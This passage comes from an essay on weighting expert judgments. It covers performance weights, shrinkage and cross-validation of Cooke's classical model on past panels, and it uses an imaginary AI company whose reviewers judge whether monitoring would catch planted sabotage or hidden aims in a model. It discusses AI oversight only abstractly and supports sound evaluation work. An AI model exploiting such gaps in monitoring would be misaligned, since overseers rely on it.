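
Now suppose that the target questions are harder for the first judge only, perhaps because that judge did well on the seeds by knowing the company's past exercises in detail. If the judge's accuracy falls to 0.55, weighting is right 55 per cent of the time, while the majority is right 0.55 × 0.84 + 0.45 × 0.36 = 62 per cent of the time. The seed scores would be the same in both cases, so the organiser could not use them to tell which case applied.

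To find the break-even point, let x be the first judge's accuracy on the targets and q the accuracy of each of the others. The majority is right with probability q² + 2q(1 − q)x, and weighting with probability x. The two are equal when

x/(1 − x) = (q/(1 − q))².

With q = 0.6 the right-hand side is 2.25, so x = 0.69. The first judge can lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy before a simple majority becomes the better rule. If the organiser thinks the judge's accuracy on the target will be either 0.9 or 0.55, weighting is worthwhile as long as the probability that it will be 0.9 is above 41 per cent.

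These thresholds assume that the other two judges stay at 0.6, but hard questions are usually hard for everyone. If the others fall to 0.52, the break-even accuracy is only 0.54, and a first judge who has fallen from 0.9 to 0.65 should still decide alone. So weighting can work even when seed scores greatly overstate accuracy on the target questions, as long as the best judges on the seeds remain better than the rest by a wide enough margin. This condition is weaker than equal accuracy on every item, but easy seeds still cannot show that judges meet it.

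### Errors that judges share, and errors in one direction

Suppose two reviewers trained at the same laboratory, have the same blind spots and always give the same answer, which is right 80 per cent of the time. A third reviewer works independently and is right 90 per cent of the time. The formula gives the pair a combined weight of 2.77 (1.39 each), which always outvotes the third reviewer's 2.20, so the panel is right 80 per cent of the time. If the company counted the pair as one opinion, the third reviewer would decide and the panel would be right 90 per cent of the time.

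In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) works out how much a second opinion adds. Suppose X says yes and then Y does too. Y's answer should further raise the odds that yes is correct only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A blind follower of X therefore adds nothing, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as X. Someone who follows X 80 per cent of the time also adds nothing if they do so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong.

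An organiser can look for shared errors by comparing which seeds the judges missed, as well as how many. If two judges err independently and each misses two of ten equally hard seeds, the chance that they miss the same two is 1 in 45. Shared misses may only mean that those two seeds were hard, so the organiser should also check how everyone else did on them.

A reviewer may also be better at recognising sound arguments than unsound ones. If nine of the ten seeds are sound, a reviewer who approves everything scores 0.9 without distinguishing between them. The company can fix this by using similar numbers of sound and unsound seeds and giving each reviewer two weights, one for a yes and one for a no. The derivation above then sets the weight of a yes to the logarithm of the ratio between the reviewer's approval rates for sound and unsound arguments. Someone who approves 95 per cent of sound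 arguments and 40 per cent of unsound ones has a yes weight of ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.87 and a no weight of ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48. This reviewer's no should count for nearly three times as much as their yes because they seldom reject sound arguments.

### Weights estimated from a few seeds

In practice, the organiser knows only the judges' seed scores, which depend partly on luck. With ten seeds, a judge whose true accuracy is 0.6 outscores one whose true accuracy is 0.7 about 24 per cent of the time, and the two tie 17 per cent of the time. Reducing the weaker judge's chance of scoring higher to 5 per cent would take about 110 seeds.

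Putting the raw scores into the formula increases the effect of this luck. Eight right answers out of ten give a weight of 1.39 and nine give 2.20, so one more right answer adds as much weight as two judges with an accuracy of 0.6 have together. Ten out of ten gives an infinite weight, so a judge with a perfect score decides the result alone. A judge with an accuracy of 0.9 will get a perfect score 35 per cent of the time.

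Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that when judges' accuracies are unknown, no rule is best for every possible set of accuracies. They simulated panels of five and compared log-odds weights based on raw scores with a cruder weight, the score minus one half. When the accuracies were fixed at the values most favourable to log-odds weights, those weights still needed about 13 seed questions per judge to overtake the cruder ones. When the accuracies were drawn at random from between 0 and 1, they needed about 60. In this second simulation, half of the judges were worse than chance and a simple majority was right only 50 per cent of the time, so it doesn't show how well equal weights would do on a real panel.

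One remedy is to start from an estimate of how accurate judges usually are and let the seeds change it gradually. Berend and Kontorovich express that estimate as a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, with two parameters, α and β. For a judge who gets k of m seeds right, the best weight is then

w = ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)).

The formula treats the judge as having already answered α questions correctly and β incorrectly. If α is 14 and β is 6, the organiser expects an average accuracy of 0.7 and expects about two thirds of judges to lie between 0.6 and 0.8. Before the test every judge has the same weight, and a short test moves the weights only a little way apart. Statisticians call this shrinkage, here towards equal weights. It can change who decides, as in these three versions of the three-judge example:

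| Seeds | Right answers | Weights from raw scores | Weights after shrinkage | Who decides after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9, 6, 6 | 2.20, 0.41, 0.41 | 1.19, 0.69, 0.69 | The majority |
| 20 | 18, 12, 12 | 2.20, 0.41, 0.41 | 1.39, 0.62, 0.62 | The first judge |
| 100 | 90, 60, 60 | 2.20, 0.41, 0.41 | 1.87, 0.48, 0.48 | The first judge |

The result depends on the starting estimate of how much judges differ. An organiser who expects larger differences should shrink less, and past panels from the same field are probably the best source for the estimate. The classical model has no comparable step, and its optimised weights often go to a single expert.

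Estimation error also helps to explain why a simple average of several forecasts is hard to beat. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights based on past accuracy should in theory do better. Suppose two forecasters make independent, unbiased errors, and their average squared errors are 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined squared error of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4 per cent more. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 also give 0.625, so an organiser who typically misjudges the best weight by more than 0.1 would do better to use equal weights. By a rough calculation, the organiser needs about 23 past forecasts from each person to get within that margin.

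If the squared errors are 1 and 9 instead, equal weights give a squared error of 2.5 and the best weights give 0.9, so even badly estimated weights are likely to beat equal ones. The case for weighting is strongest where judges differ greatly in accuracy. Experts on the panels behind the classical model differ greatly in calibration, which may be why the model's supporters are more optimistic about weighting than most people who combine economic forecasts.

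Shrinkage allows for bad luck on the seeds, but not for seeds that test the wrong skill.

### When a track record is a reason for trust

The Slate Star Codex post *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) argues, half in jest, for very broad transfer. It suggests finding economists who accepted an early date for the settlement of the Americas when that view was unpopular, and then following their investment advice. If people have a general ability to tell good claims from bad, it should work in economics as well as in archaeology. But one success is weak evidence of such an ability, because a judge with an accuracy of 0.9 is only 1.5 times as likely to get a given question right as one with an accuracy of 0.6.

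Goldman asks the narrower question of how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias and track records, and thinks that track records may be the best evidence. He argues that a novice can mark experts' past answers and still need the experts, because a claim can be out of a novice's reach at one time and easy to check at another. In 2001 few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. A novice can therefore confirm that somebody has a special way of knowing without learning what it is.

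This argument applies directly to target questions whose answers will arrive later, such as whether a model causes a reported security incident within six months. Goldman adds that many expert questions have a huge number of possible answers, so a correct answer is unlikely to be a lucky guess. A doctor, for example, has to choose among thousands of medicines. Yes-or-no seeds are much easier to guess. If twenty panelists guess at random on ten such seeds, the chance that at least one of them gets eight or more right is about two in three. Seeds with numerical answers, like the company's counts of missed sabotage, are harder to guess.

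Even when answers arrive, people may not learn from them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on what skilled intuition requires, although Kahneman had studied the failures of expert intuition and Klein its successes. The environment must offer reliable cues, and people need enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Both conditions hold in neonatal intensive care, where some nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but not in forecasting political events decades ahead. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of a physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid, then infected them while checking their tongues with unwashed hands, making the predictions come true.

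Forecasts of AI incidents meet these conditions poorly, because there have been few advanced models and reviewers seldom learn whether their forecasts were right. A defender of seed testing can reply that Kahneman and Klein are writing about intuition, whereas a reviewer has weeks to analyse a safety case. Goldman uses the first Moon landing as an example of expertise that outsiders can recognise, even though nobody had practised landing there. But the engineers could test engines and guidance systems separately, and they had good theories of how the parts would work together. Reviewers of AI systems have fewer chances to test parts separately and weaker theories of how the parts interact.

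When a claim may never be checked, such as the claim that a model has no hidden harmful aims, the case for trusting overseers who did well on seed questions depends on how far their skill extends. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs in a field and can use it to answer new questions there. On that definition, a good record on the seeds supports trust on the target if both belong to the same field. Kahneman and Klein give reasons to define fields narrowly. They think expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others that look similar. Auditors may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much weaker at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters do better on temperature than on hail. Kahneman and Klein add that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where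 the skill ends. The auditors' weakness at spotting fraud is a concern for the imaginary company, whose reviewers have to judge a model that may be hiding something.

*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, by the philosopher Nguyen, offers a partial answer. Outsiders cannot tell good particle physics from bad, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. A field that outsiders cannot test may therefore earn their trust through its links to one they can. Nguyen also describes trusting a friend's judgment on racial sensitivity, a subject on which one's own judgment is poor, because the friend has shown good judgment on other moral questions. Both arguments need a connection between what people can check and what they cannot. The company could argue for such a connection if judging the exercises and judging the new model required the same understanding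 of how monitoring fails. It could also include several kinds of seed questions, some much closer to the target than others, and see whether the same reviewers do well on all of them. If the reviewers' ranking changed from one kind to the next, the company would have a strong reason to return to equal weights.

Nguyen writes mainly about fields with neither an outside test nor a link to a field that has one. On these "cognitive islands", only people who already have some expertise can recognise it in others. Morality is one of his likeliest examples, and it bears on targets with no agreed standard of correctness, such as how much risk a company may impose on the public. No later event will settle that question for a novice, so a novice can't use Goldman's method, and the lack of feedback means that Kahneman and Klein's conditions aren't met. Nguyen still thinks advice can be useful there,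 because someone whose arguments repeatedly change one's mind for what seem good reasons is probably the better judge. But people with different values will recognise different experts, so in his view no credential can be acceptable to everyone. People therefore have reason to listen to one another about acceptable risk, but a company has no basis for a set of weights that it could ask the public to accept.

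He also warns that people who choose advisers by their own flawed judgment, even in good faith, will choose advisers with similar flaws and then take the advisers' agreement as confirmation. Seed tests are meant to prevent this on factual questions, since the answers do not depend on what the organiser believes, but the organiser still has to decide which seeds resemble the target. If the company's engineers wrongly believe that sabotage will look like the kinds they have planted, they will favour reviewers who share that belief. That mistake would be easier to detect if people who expect the monitoring to fail designed some of the exercises.

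## Cross-validation on past expert panels

Cross-validation lets analysts test performance weights out of sample on old expert panels. They compute the weights from some of a panel's seeds (the training set) and score the pooled answers on the rest (the test set), so luck on the training seeds cannot raise the score. Researchers have disagreed since 2008 about how to split the seeds and score the result. Performance weights beat equal weights in most of these tests, mainly because they produce narrower pooled ranges.

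### The TU Delft database

Most of the evidence comes from the TU Delft database. Cooke and Goossens published it in 2008 with 45 panels, each of which had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seeds. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, added 33 panels run between 2006 and March 2015, which had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds each. They left out two large programmes, one on a volcano and one for the World Health Organization, because the same experts sat on many of the panels. In their 2018 overview, Colson and Cooke report that the World Health Organization experts did worse than those in the database, possibly because analysts questioned them remotely. The panels in the database may therefore have performed better than expert panels usually do.

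Even so, the experts in it vary widely in accuracy. By one count, 227 of the 320 experts in the 33 later panels had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 (the 2018 overview gives 233). More than half scored below 0.005 and about a third below 0.0001. Some of these scores are probably too low, because seeds from the same source are seldom independent, but that cannot explain the gaps between experts who answered the same questions. The best expert in a panel typically had an accuracy score 890,000 times that of the worst. About two thirds of the panels had at least two experts above 0.05, and about a fifth had none. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) extended the later set to 49 panels in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, and the pattern held, with only 133 of 516 experts scoring above 0.05.

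When scored on the same seed questions that produced them, optimised global weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in all but one of the 33 later panels. The average ratio between the two scores was 3.36 (a geometric mean). This is weak evidence, because the analyst has already picked the cut-off that gives the pool its highest score on those questions. Without that step the advantage shrinks, and the performance-weighted pool was less accurate than the equally weighted one in 30 per cent of the panels.

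### Leaving out one question at a time

Clemen ran the first out-of-sample test in 2008. He removed one seed, recomputed the weights from the others, and used them to predict the removed seed. After doing this for every seed in a panel, he scored all the predictions together. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 21 per cent chance of a result at least that favourable. Using the same kind of test, Lin and Cheng found performance weights significantly better across 28 panels in 2008, but found no significant difference across 40 panels in 2009. Both results are hard to rely on because Colson and Cooke found large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those in the original database.

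Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's results and confirmed them, but argued that the method is unfair to performance weights. Removing a seed question also removes the evidence against any expert who got it wrong, so that expert has more weight when the pool predicts that question.

Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, illustrates the problem with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. The analyst weights each expert by how probable that expert's forecasts made the observed tosses. Suppose that ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have then done equally well, each gets half the weight, and the pool gives heads a probability of 0.5. Now remove one tail. With five heads and four tails left, the first expert's forecasts fit four times as well, and the weights become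 0.8 and 0.2. The pool's probability of heads rises to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

so it gives the missing tail only 0.32. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head. Over all ten tosses the performance-weighted pool looks worse than the equally weighted one by a factor of (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about a hundredth, although the two pools are identical when they use all the data.

The example is correct, but it is a special case. Ten tosses of a fair coin split evenly only about a quarter of the time. If they land seven heads and three tails, leaving out one toss at a time makes the performance-weighted pool look 1.6 times *better* than the equally weighted one, although equal weights are ideal for a fair coin. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the method gives an unbiased estimate of how a pool trained on nine tosses would predict a new one, at least for scores that add up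 across questions. The classical model's accuracy score does not add up this way, so some real bias may remain. But part of what Cooke calls bias is instability in the weights, because if dropping one answer can change them from equal to four to one, adding one could do the same.

This instability also occurs in real panels. In a study of how radioactive material disperses in the air, which used 23 seeds, one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 depending on which single seed was removed, and another's ranged from 0 to 0.59.

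Cooke's own alternative was to split the seeds in half, compute weights from each half, and score them on the other. He could do this for 13 panels with at least 16 seeds. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, but these are not independent, since each panel supplies two. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine panels, lost both in two and split the other two. If the split panels are left out, chance would produce nine or more wins out of 11 about 3 per cent of the time. One of the nine, a panel on soil, was hardly a success, because both pools had an accuracy of 0.001 or less in each half.

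### Testing every split

In 2014, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tested every way of splitting the seed questions into a training set and a test set. A panel with 10 seed questions has 1,022 possible splits, and a panel with 17 has 131,070. For each panel, they averaged the scores over all training sets of the same size. Cooke then averaged the ratios of performance-weighted to equal-weighted scores over the sizes. Performance weights scored higher in 45 of 62 studies, and their combined score was 2.46 times as high on average.

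Some of the 62 studies were pieces of the same panel, with the same experts, because Eggstaff and colleagues had split the panels with the most seeds to keep the computing manageable. Colson and Cooke removed those pieces and any studies that were also in their own set, which left performance weights with 31 wins in 40. Adding their own results on the same measure brought the total to 54 wins in 73 panels. Luck alone would produce that about once in 40,000 times, so performance weights do have some advantage on seeds that were not used to set them. How large that advantage is and what it consists of are harder to establish.

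A single panel provides little evidence about either. Cooke simulated a perfectly calibrated source of forecasts and a severely overconfident one, whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only 60 per cent of the time. The overconfident source got the better accuracy score 24 per cent of the time on five test seeds and 14 per cent of the time on ten. Distinguishing the perfectly calibrated source from a more mildly overconfident one, whose ranges contain the truth 80 per cent of the time, would take about 75 panels with five test seeds each. Cooke thinks that performance-weighted and equally weighted pools usually differ in accuracy by no more than these two sources do.

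### The 80 per cent split

Any split of a small set of seeds has a drawback, because training on only a few gives erratic weights that differ greatly from those the panel would really have used, while testing on only a few makes it hard to tell a good pool from a bad one. In 2013 Cooke recommended keeping at least eight seeds for the test. In 2017 Colson and Cooke preferred to train on 80 per cent of the seeds, because the weights are then more stable and closer to the panel's real ones. With ten seeds, this means computing weights from eight and testing them on the other two, for all 45 possible splits.

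On this measure performance weights won in 26 of the 33 later panels, and their average combined score was 1.44 times that of equal weights. Other splits give a weaker result in the same direction:

| Share of seeds used for training | Panels won, of 33 | Average ratio of combined scores | Probability of so many wins by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 19 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| 50 per cent | 22 | 1.28 | 0.04 |
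| 80 per cent | 26 | 1.44 | 0.001 |

At the 80 per cent split, the performance-weighted pools had about three quarters of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted pools, but twice the information. Multiplying these ratios gives a combined score about 1.5 times as high, close to the observed 1.44. Performance weighting therefore scored higher out of sample because its distributions were more concentrated, even though they were less well calibrated.

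Results also varied widely around the average. In a panel on errors by flight crews, the performance-weighted pool scored seven times as high as the equally weighted one. In San Diego, where eight experts judged the effectiveness of surgical procedures, it scored less than half as high, and it did worse than equal weights at every size of training set. An analyst could not have predicted this from its score on all ten seeds, where it beat equal weights by 0.61 to 0.36. But the best individual expert in San Diego had a statistical accuracy of only 0.03, so the panel had no reliable expert to give more weight to. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst might use equal weights for a panel where performance weights do well on all the seeds but fail cross-validation.

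The accuracy of the best expert was also the best predictor of success across the 33 panels, with a rank correlation of 0.50. The average ratio was 1.54 when that expert scored above 0.05 and 1.14 when the score was lower. This fits the theory that weighting helps when some judges are much better than the rest. The number of experts, the number of seeds and the style of interview made no detectable difference, so a company cannot make weighting work just by adding seeds if none of its reviewers is well calibrated.

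Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, repeated the test on the enlarged set of 49 panels. Performance weights did better in 42, with an average ratio of 1.63. The weights were still unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seeds, eight experts received weight from at least one training set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which seeds the analyst held back. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general and not any particular set of weights, but an organisation running one panel has to rely on a particular set.

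### What the combined score rewards

Accuracy dominates the combined score by design, and on ten or more seeds it does so in practice. With two test seeds, which is what the 80 per cent split leaves in a ten-seed panel, accuracy has much less room to vary. The formula for statistical accuracy gives only five possible results:

| Where the two true values fall | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both inside the 90 per cent ranges, on opposite sides of the median | 0.94 |
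| Both inside, on the same side of the median | 0.36 |
| One inside and one outside | 0.19 |
| Both outside, at opposite ends | 0.03 |
| Both outside, at the same end | 0.007 |

A perfectly calibrated pool averages 0.56 for accuracy on such a test, and a severely overconfident one, whose 90 per cent ranges miss 40 per cent of the time, averages 0.33. If the overconfident pool has twice the information, its combined score is higher, at 0.65 to 0.56. By Cooke's simulations, the same two pools would average 0.44 and 0.13 for accuracy on ten test seeds, which would give the calibrated pool the higher combined score, at 0.44 to 0.26. So a small test set favours the more informative pool, which is nearly always the performance-weighted one. Colson and Cooke say that the weakness of a small test applies equally to both pools and does not affect the ratio between them, but this calculation suggests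 that it does. This effect may also be one reason the ratio in their results rises as the test set shrinks.

The two tests gave opposite results for a panel on child health insurance in Nebraska. It was the only panel in which performance weights lost to equal weights on the full set of ten seeds, with an accuracy of 0.03 against 0.37. On the 80 per cent split, performance weights scored 1.73 times as high as equal weights, and the panel counts as one of the 26 wins.

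Across the 49 panels, the average out-of-sample accuracy was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues call the difference a modest penalty. If every test had used two seeds and the misses had fallen evenly on both sides, a score of 0.54 would correspond to 90 per cent ranges that miss about 12 per cent of the time, and 0.43 to ranges that miss about 26 per cent of the time. This conversion is rough because the larger panels had three or more test seeds. The performance-weighted ranges are narrower, though. By Cooke and colleagues' rule of thumb, doubling the information roughly halves the width of a range.

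Whether that is a good exchange depends on the decision. Someone setting a budget might accept a range half as wide that misses twice as often, but the imaginary company might not, because its worst outcome is to be confidently wrong about its monitoring. It could reasonably consider only the accuracy results, where equal weights do slightly better.

To test whether the choice of accuracy measure affects the result, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) applied five measures to the same 49 panels in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*. One was the classical score, which uses only the bin each true value falls in. The other four also use the value's position within the bin. Performance weights were more statistically accurate than equal weights on four of the five measures. The exception was a version of the continuous ranked probability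 score, which compares an expert's whole distribution with the true value. Rongen and colleagues largely discount this result because the score overlooks important biases, and Nane and Cooke had already found that it does not detect experts whose answers are consistently too high or too low. Agreement among the measures makes it unlikely that the advantage of performance weights comes from one formula, but it does not show that the advantage carries over to new questions.

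### Whether experts differ by more than luck

Supporters of equal weights could accept all of these results and still suspect that the differences between experts are mostly noise. An expert may have been tired, or unlucky with the choice of seeds. Cooke and colleagues use the term "random expert hypothesis" for the idea that all the differences are noise, and they test it without splitting the seeds.

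Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. Each time, they randomly reassigned the experts' answers to every seed question, so that each "scrambled expert" had one real answer per question, but from a mixture of people. If experts' scores differed only by chance, the original panels should look like the scrambled ones. Under that hypothesis, the original panel's average accuracy should have ranked in the top 5 per cent in two or three panels, but it did so in 20. The worst experts stood out even more clearly than the best, with scores lower than scrambling could easily reproduce. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the hypothesis may still be true in about a fifth of the panels.

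This is good evidence that experts' habits, such as giving ranges that are too narrow, last at least through one interview. An expert who does this on the seeds will probably do it on the targets an hour later. Cooke and colleagues also claim that rejecting the hypothesis means rejecting the belief that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. That does not follow, because real differences between experts can be too small, or too hard to measure with ten seeds, to be worth using, as in the forecast combination puzzle.

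Some errors also depend more on the question than on the expert. For the 2018 ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke recorded where each true value fell in each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55 per cent of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2 per cent. The experts therefore tended to be too high or too low on the same questions, and weights can do little about an error that the whole panel shares. The small difference between experts does not mean that they were equally good, because someone who misses equally often in both directions has the same average as someone who never misses.

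### How close the medians come

Many organisers want a single best estimate, but the classical model's scores do not directly reward the accuracy of such estimates. In his 2008 reply to Clemen, Cooke cited earlier work that had found no significant difference in this accuracy between performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools. Eggstaff and colleagues later found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74 per cent of 75 million out-of-sample predictions. The 75 million figure overstates the amount of evidence, because all of those predictions reuse the seed questions from 62 studies, but 74 per cent is still well above half.

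Cooke and colleagues measured the size of the errors on 570 seeds. The plain average of the experts' medians, which is what an organiser would get by asking everyone for a best guess, had errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool. Its errors were 1.46 times as large as those of a pool that gave every expert's full distribution equal weight. The equally weighted pool's errors were therefore only about 13 per cent larger than those of the performance-weighted pool, so most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their distributions.

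One seed question asked how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up, while the medians of both the equally weighted and the performance-weighted pools were close to 200. An organiser without good seed questions can therefore still get this benefit by using the equally weighted pool.

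### From seeds to other seeds

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, asked whether unequal weights are worthwhile, with the classical model as their main target. In a reply listed under the same title in the same issue (2015), Cooke objected that their evaluation had ignored the large public record of expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), claiming in the subtitle that only experimental evidence will determine whether weighting is useful.

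Cooke's reply has force, because critics of weighting should have to explain why it performs better in most of the archive. But the archive cannot settle every objection, because analysts chose each panel's seed questions for a particular study and nobody assigned panels to methods at random. An experimenter can choose seeds without a particular study in mind, assign panels at random, and know the answers to the target questions from the start. In such experiments, though, the judges are usually less expert and the questions easier.

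The more basic limit is that cross-validation only tests how well seeds predict other seeds. A random split makes the training and test questions alike on average, but an organiser cannot assume that the seeds and targets are alike. Many of a panel's seeds also come from the same reports, so an expert who knows those reports well will do well on both halves of any split. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts differ because of something peculiar to the seed questions, the results might not extend to the targets.

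If the imaginary company computed weights from eight of its ten exercises and found that they worked on the other two, it still would not know whether the weights suit the new model. Holding out a whole type of exercise, such as all those with sabotage spread over several weeks, would be a harder and more informative test than a random split.

There is evidence that skill on one kind of question can fail to carry over to another. In 1988 Cooke, Mendel and Thijs gave experts almanac-style general-knowledge questions. Colson and Cooke report that the experts did no better on these than other people, and that their scores did not predict how well they did on questions from their own field. Analysts have drawn seed questions from the experts' field ever since. This avoids the worst mismatch, but cross-validation cannot show whether the remaining differences between seed and target questions matter.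 Checking that requires observing the true answers to the target questions, which analysts later did in only 2 of the first 45 studies and none of the next 33.

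## The record in risk analysis

Governments and international bodies have used performance weights on questions about nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions, food poisoning and invasive fish. This record shows that experts will take the tests and that officials can defend the results, but it contains much less evidence that the weighted answers were right.

### What weighting changed

The table compares the statistical accuracy of equally weighted and performance-weighted pools on nine panels. Analysts scored both pools on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights, which favours the performance-weighted pool.

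| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: spread through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Nuclear: dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Nuclear: wet deposition | 7 | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Nuclear: transport in animals | 7 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Nuclear: transport in soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Nuclear: internal doses | 8 | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
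| Nuclear: early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Montserrat volcano | 11 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Asian carp in Lake Erie | 11 | 15 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran the seven nuclear panels jointly in the 1990s. Experts estimated how radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident and how it would harm people. The seeds for dry deposition, the settling of particles on surfaces, were close to the targets. They were measured deposition velocities, but not for the exact combinations of substance, wind speed, particle size and surface that the study needed. Cooke and Goossens report that 13 of the 14 true values lay above the equally weighted pool's medians. Performance weighting gave one expert all the weight on this panel. The sponsors still used equal weights throughout, because they had chosen the panels to give different groups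 of experts an equal voice.

Analysts could not always ask experts directly about the quantities they needed. For example, models of how radioactive material moves through soil, plants and animals use transfer coefficients, but the institutes that built the models could not supply anyone able to state the uncertainty in those coefficients. Experts instead estimated quantities that could in principle be measured, and analysts worked backwards from these to the coefficients. Good seed scores would support the experts' estimates but not the analysts' inference from them.

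Scientists first used the classical model in a volcanic emergency on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where the volcano became active in 1995. They wanted a more orderly way to give advice than in 1976, when volcanologists had quarrelled in public over unrest on nearby Guadeloupe. The authorities there ordered an evacuation that lasted three months, and the feared eruption never came. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, says that the Montserrat team wrote its seed questions hastily in the first weeks, to test reasoning about hazards more than scholarship. One was about the percentage of deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows (avalanches of hot ash and gas), and another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation. These only loosely resembled the target questions, which were about the probabilities of future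 events at this volcano. More than 70 scientists and technicians had taken the test by 2006. Aspinall thinks it was an advantage that local technicians had a say, since a traditional hierarchy would probably have ignored them.

In October 2002 the panel's judgments contributed to the evacuation of part of the island's Belham Valley. Sparks and Aspinall, in *Volcanic Activity*, explain that a collapse of at least 3 million cubic metres of the volcano's lava dome would probably have reached the lower valley. The panel pooled its members' weighted estimates of the likelihood and direction of such a collapse. A simulation based on these estimates showed that evacuation would reduce the risk to the population by a factor of ten. In July 2003 the dome collapsed to the east instead, and the residents returned the next month. The panel's probabilities may still have been right, because a likely event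 does not always happen. It is also unclear how much the authorities generally relied on such advice. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, write that few if any decisions about the island's zone boundaries can be traced directly to specific advice from the panel, though most were consistent with it.

The World Health Organization's study of foodborne disease was much larger. Its organisers approached 299 experts, ended up with 72, and arranged them in 134 overlapping panels. The experts estimated what share of each disease reached people through food, water and other routes in each region of the world. They also answered 10 to 15 seed questions, such as how much of the food supply in South East Asia was rice and how much lead Nigerian children had in their blood. Knowing such figures is different from knowing how people become infected, though someone who tracks foodborne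 disease might be expected to have a rough idea of them.

*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 4 of the 72 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. Pooling their answers with equal weights gave acceptable accuracy, but the average information score was about 0.5, compared with 1.56 for individual experts. Performance weights raised the average to 1.14 but slightly reduced accuracy. They gave a higher combined score than equal weights in 69 per cent of the 112 panels with distinct membership, compared with 97 per cent in the later Delft panels. The organisers had questioned the experts remotely, in five languages, and none of the experts had done such an exercise before. The organisation used the results in its estimates of the global burden of foodborne disease.

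Asian carp had escaped into American rivers, and one proposal for keeping them out of the Great Lakes was to restore the natural barrier between the lakes and the Mississippi basin, at an estimated cost of $4 to $10 billion. Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, asked 11 experts how large a carp population Lake Erie would support, what would happen to the native fish and how well various deterrents would work. The seed questions came from annual surveys of the biomass and diets of fish already in the lake, so none of them were about Asian carp.

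This panel was one of the best calibrated on record, with nine experts scoring above 0.05. Even so, one expert with an accuracy of 0.76 received all the weight, while four others who scored between 0.53 and 0.67 received none. By Hanea and Nane's standard, differences that small are no reason to prefer one expert to another. One of the four had a higher combined score than the chosen expert but received no weight because of the cut-off rule. If the deterrents succeed, nobody will ever observe the population the experts were asked about.

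The outcomes predicted in the ice-sheet studies are decades away. The 2018 study followed a 2013 study of sea-level rise that *Nature Climate Change* later picked as one of ten articles to represent its first five years. Cooke wrote in *Resources* that the classical model helped overcome other scientists' suspicion of the 2013 study. This is good evidence that scientists find the method defensible, but it is not evidence that the experts' estimates of sea-level rise are accurate.

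### When the answers arrived

Of the two Delft studies whose target answers later became known, only one had targets separate from the seeds.

In the study of Dutch office rents, three portfolio managers and two risk analysts gave ranges for 16 seed questions, which were quarterly rent indices for large cities. The targets were the rents of buildings that their investment firm managed, 15 of which were known a year later. On the seed questions alone, the performance-weighted pool had an accuracy of 0.33 and the equally weighted pool 0.06. On all 31 items, the figures were 0.82 and 0.005.

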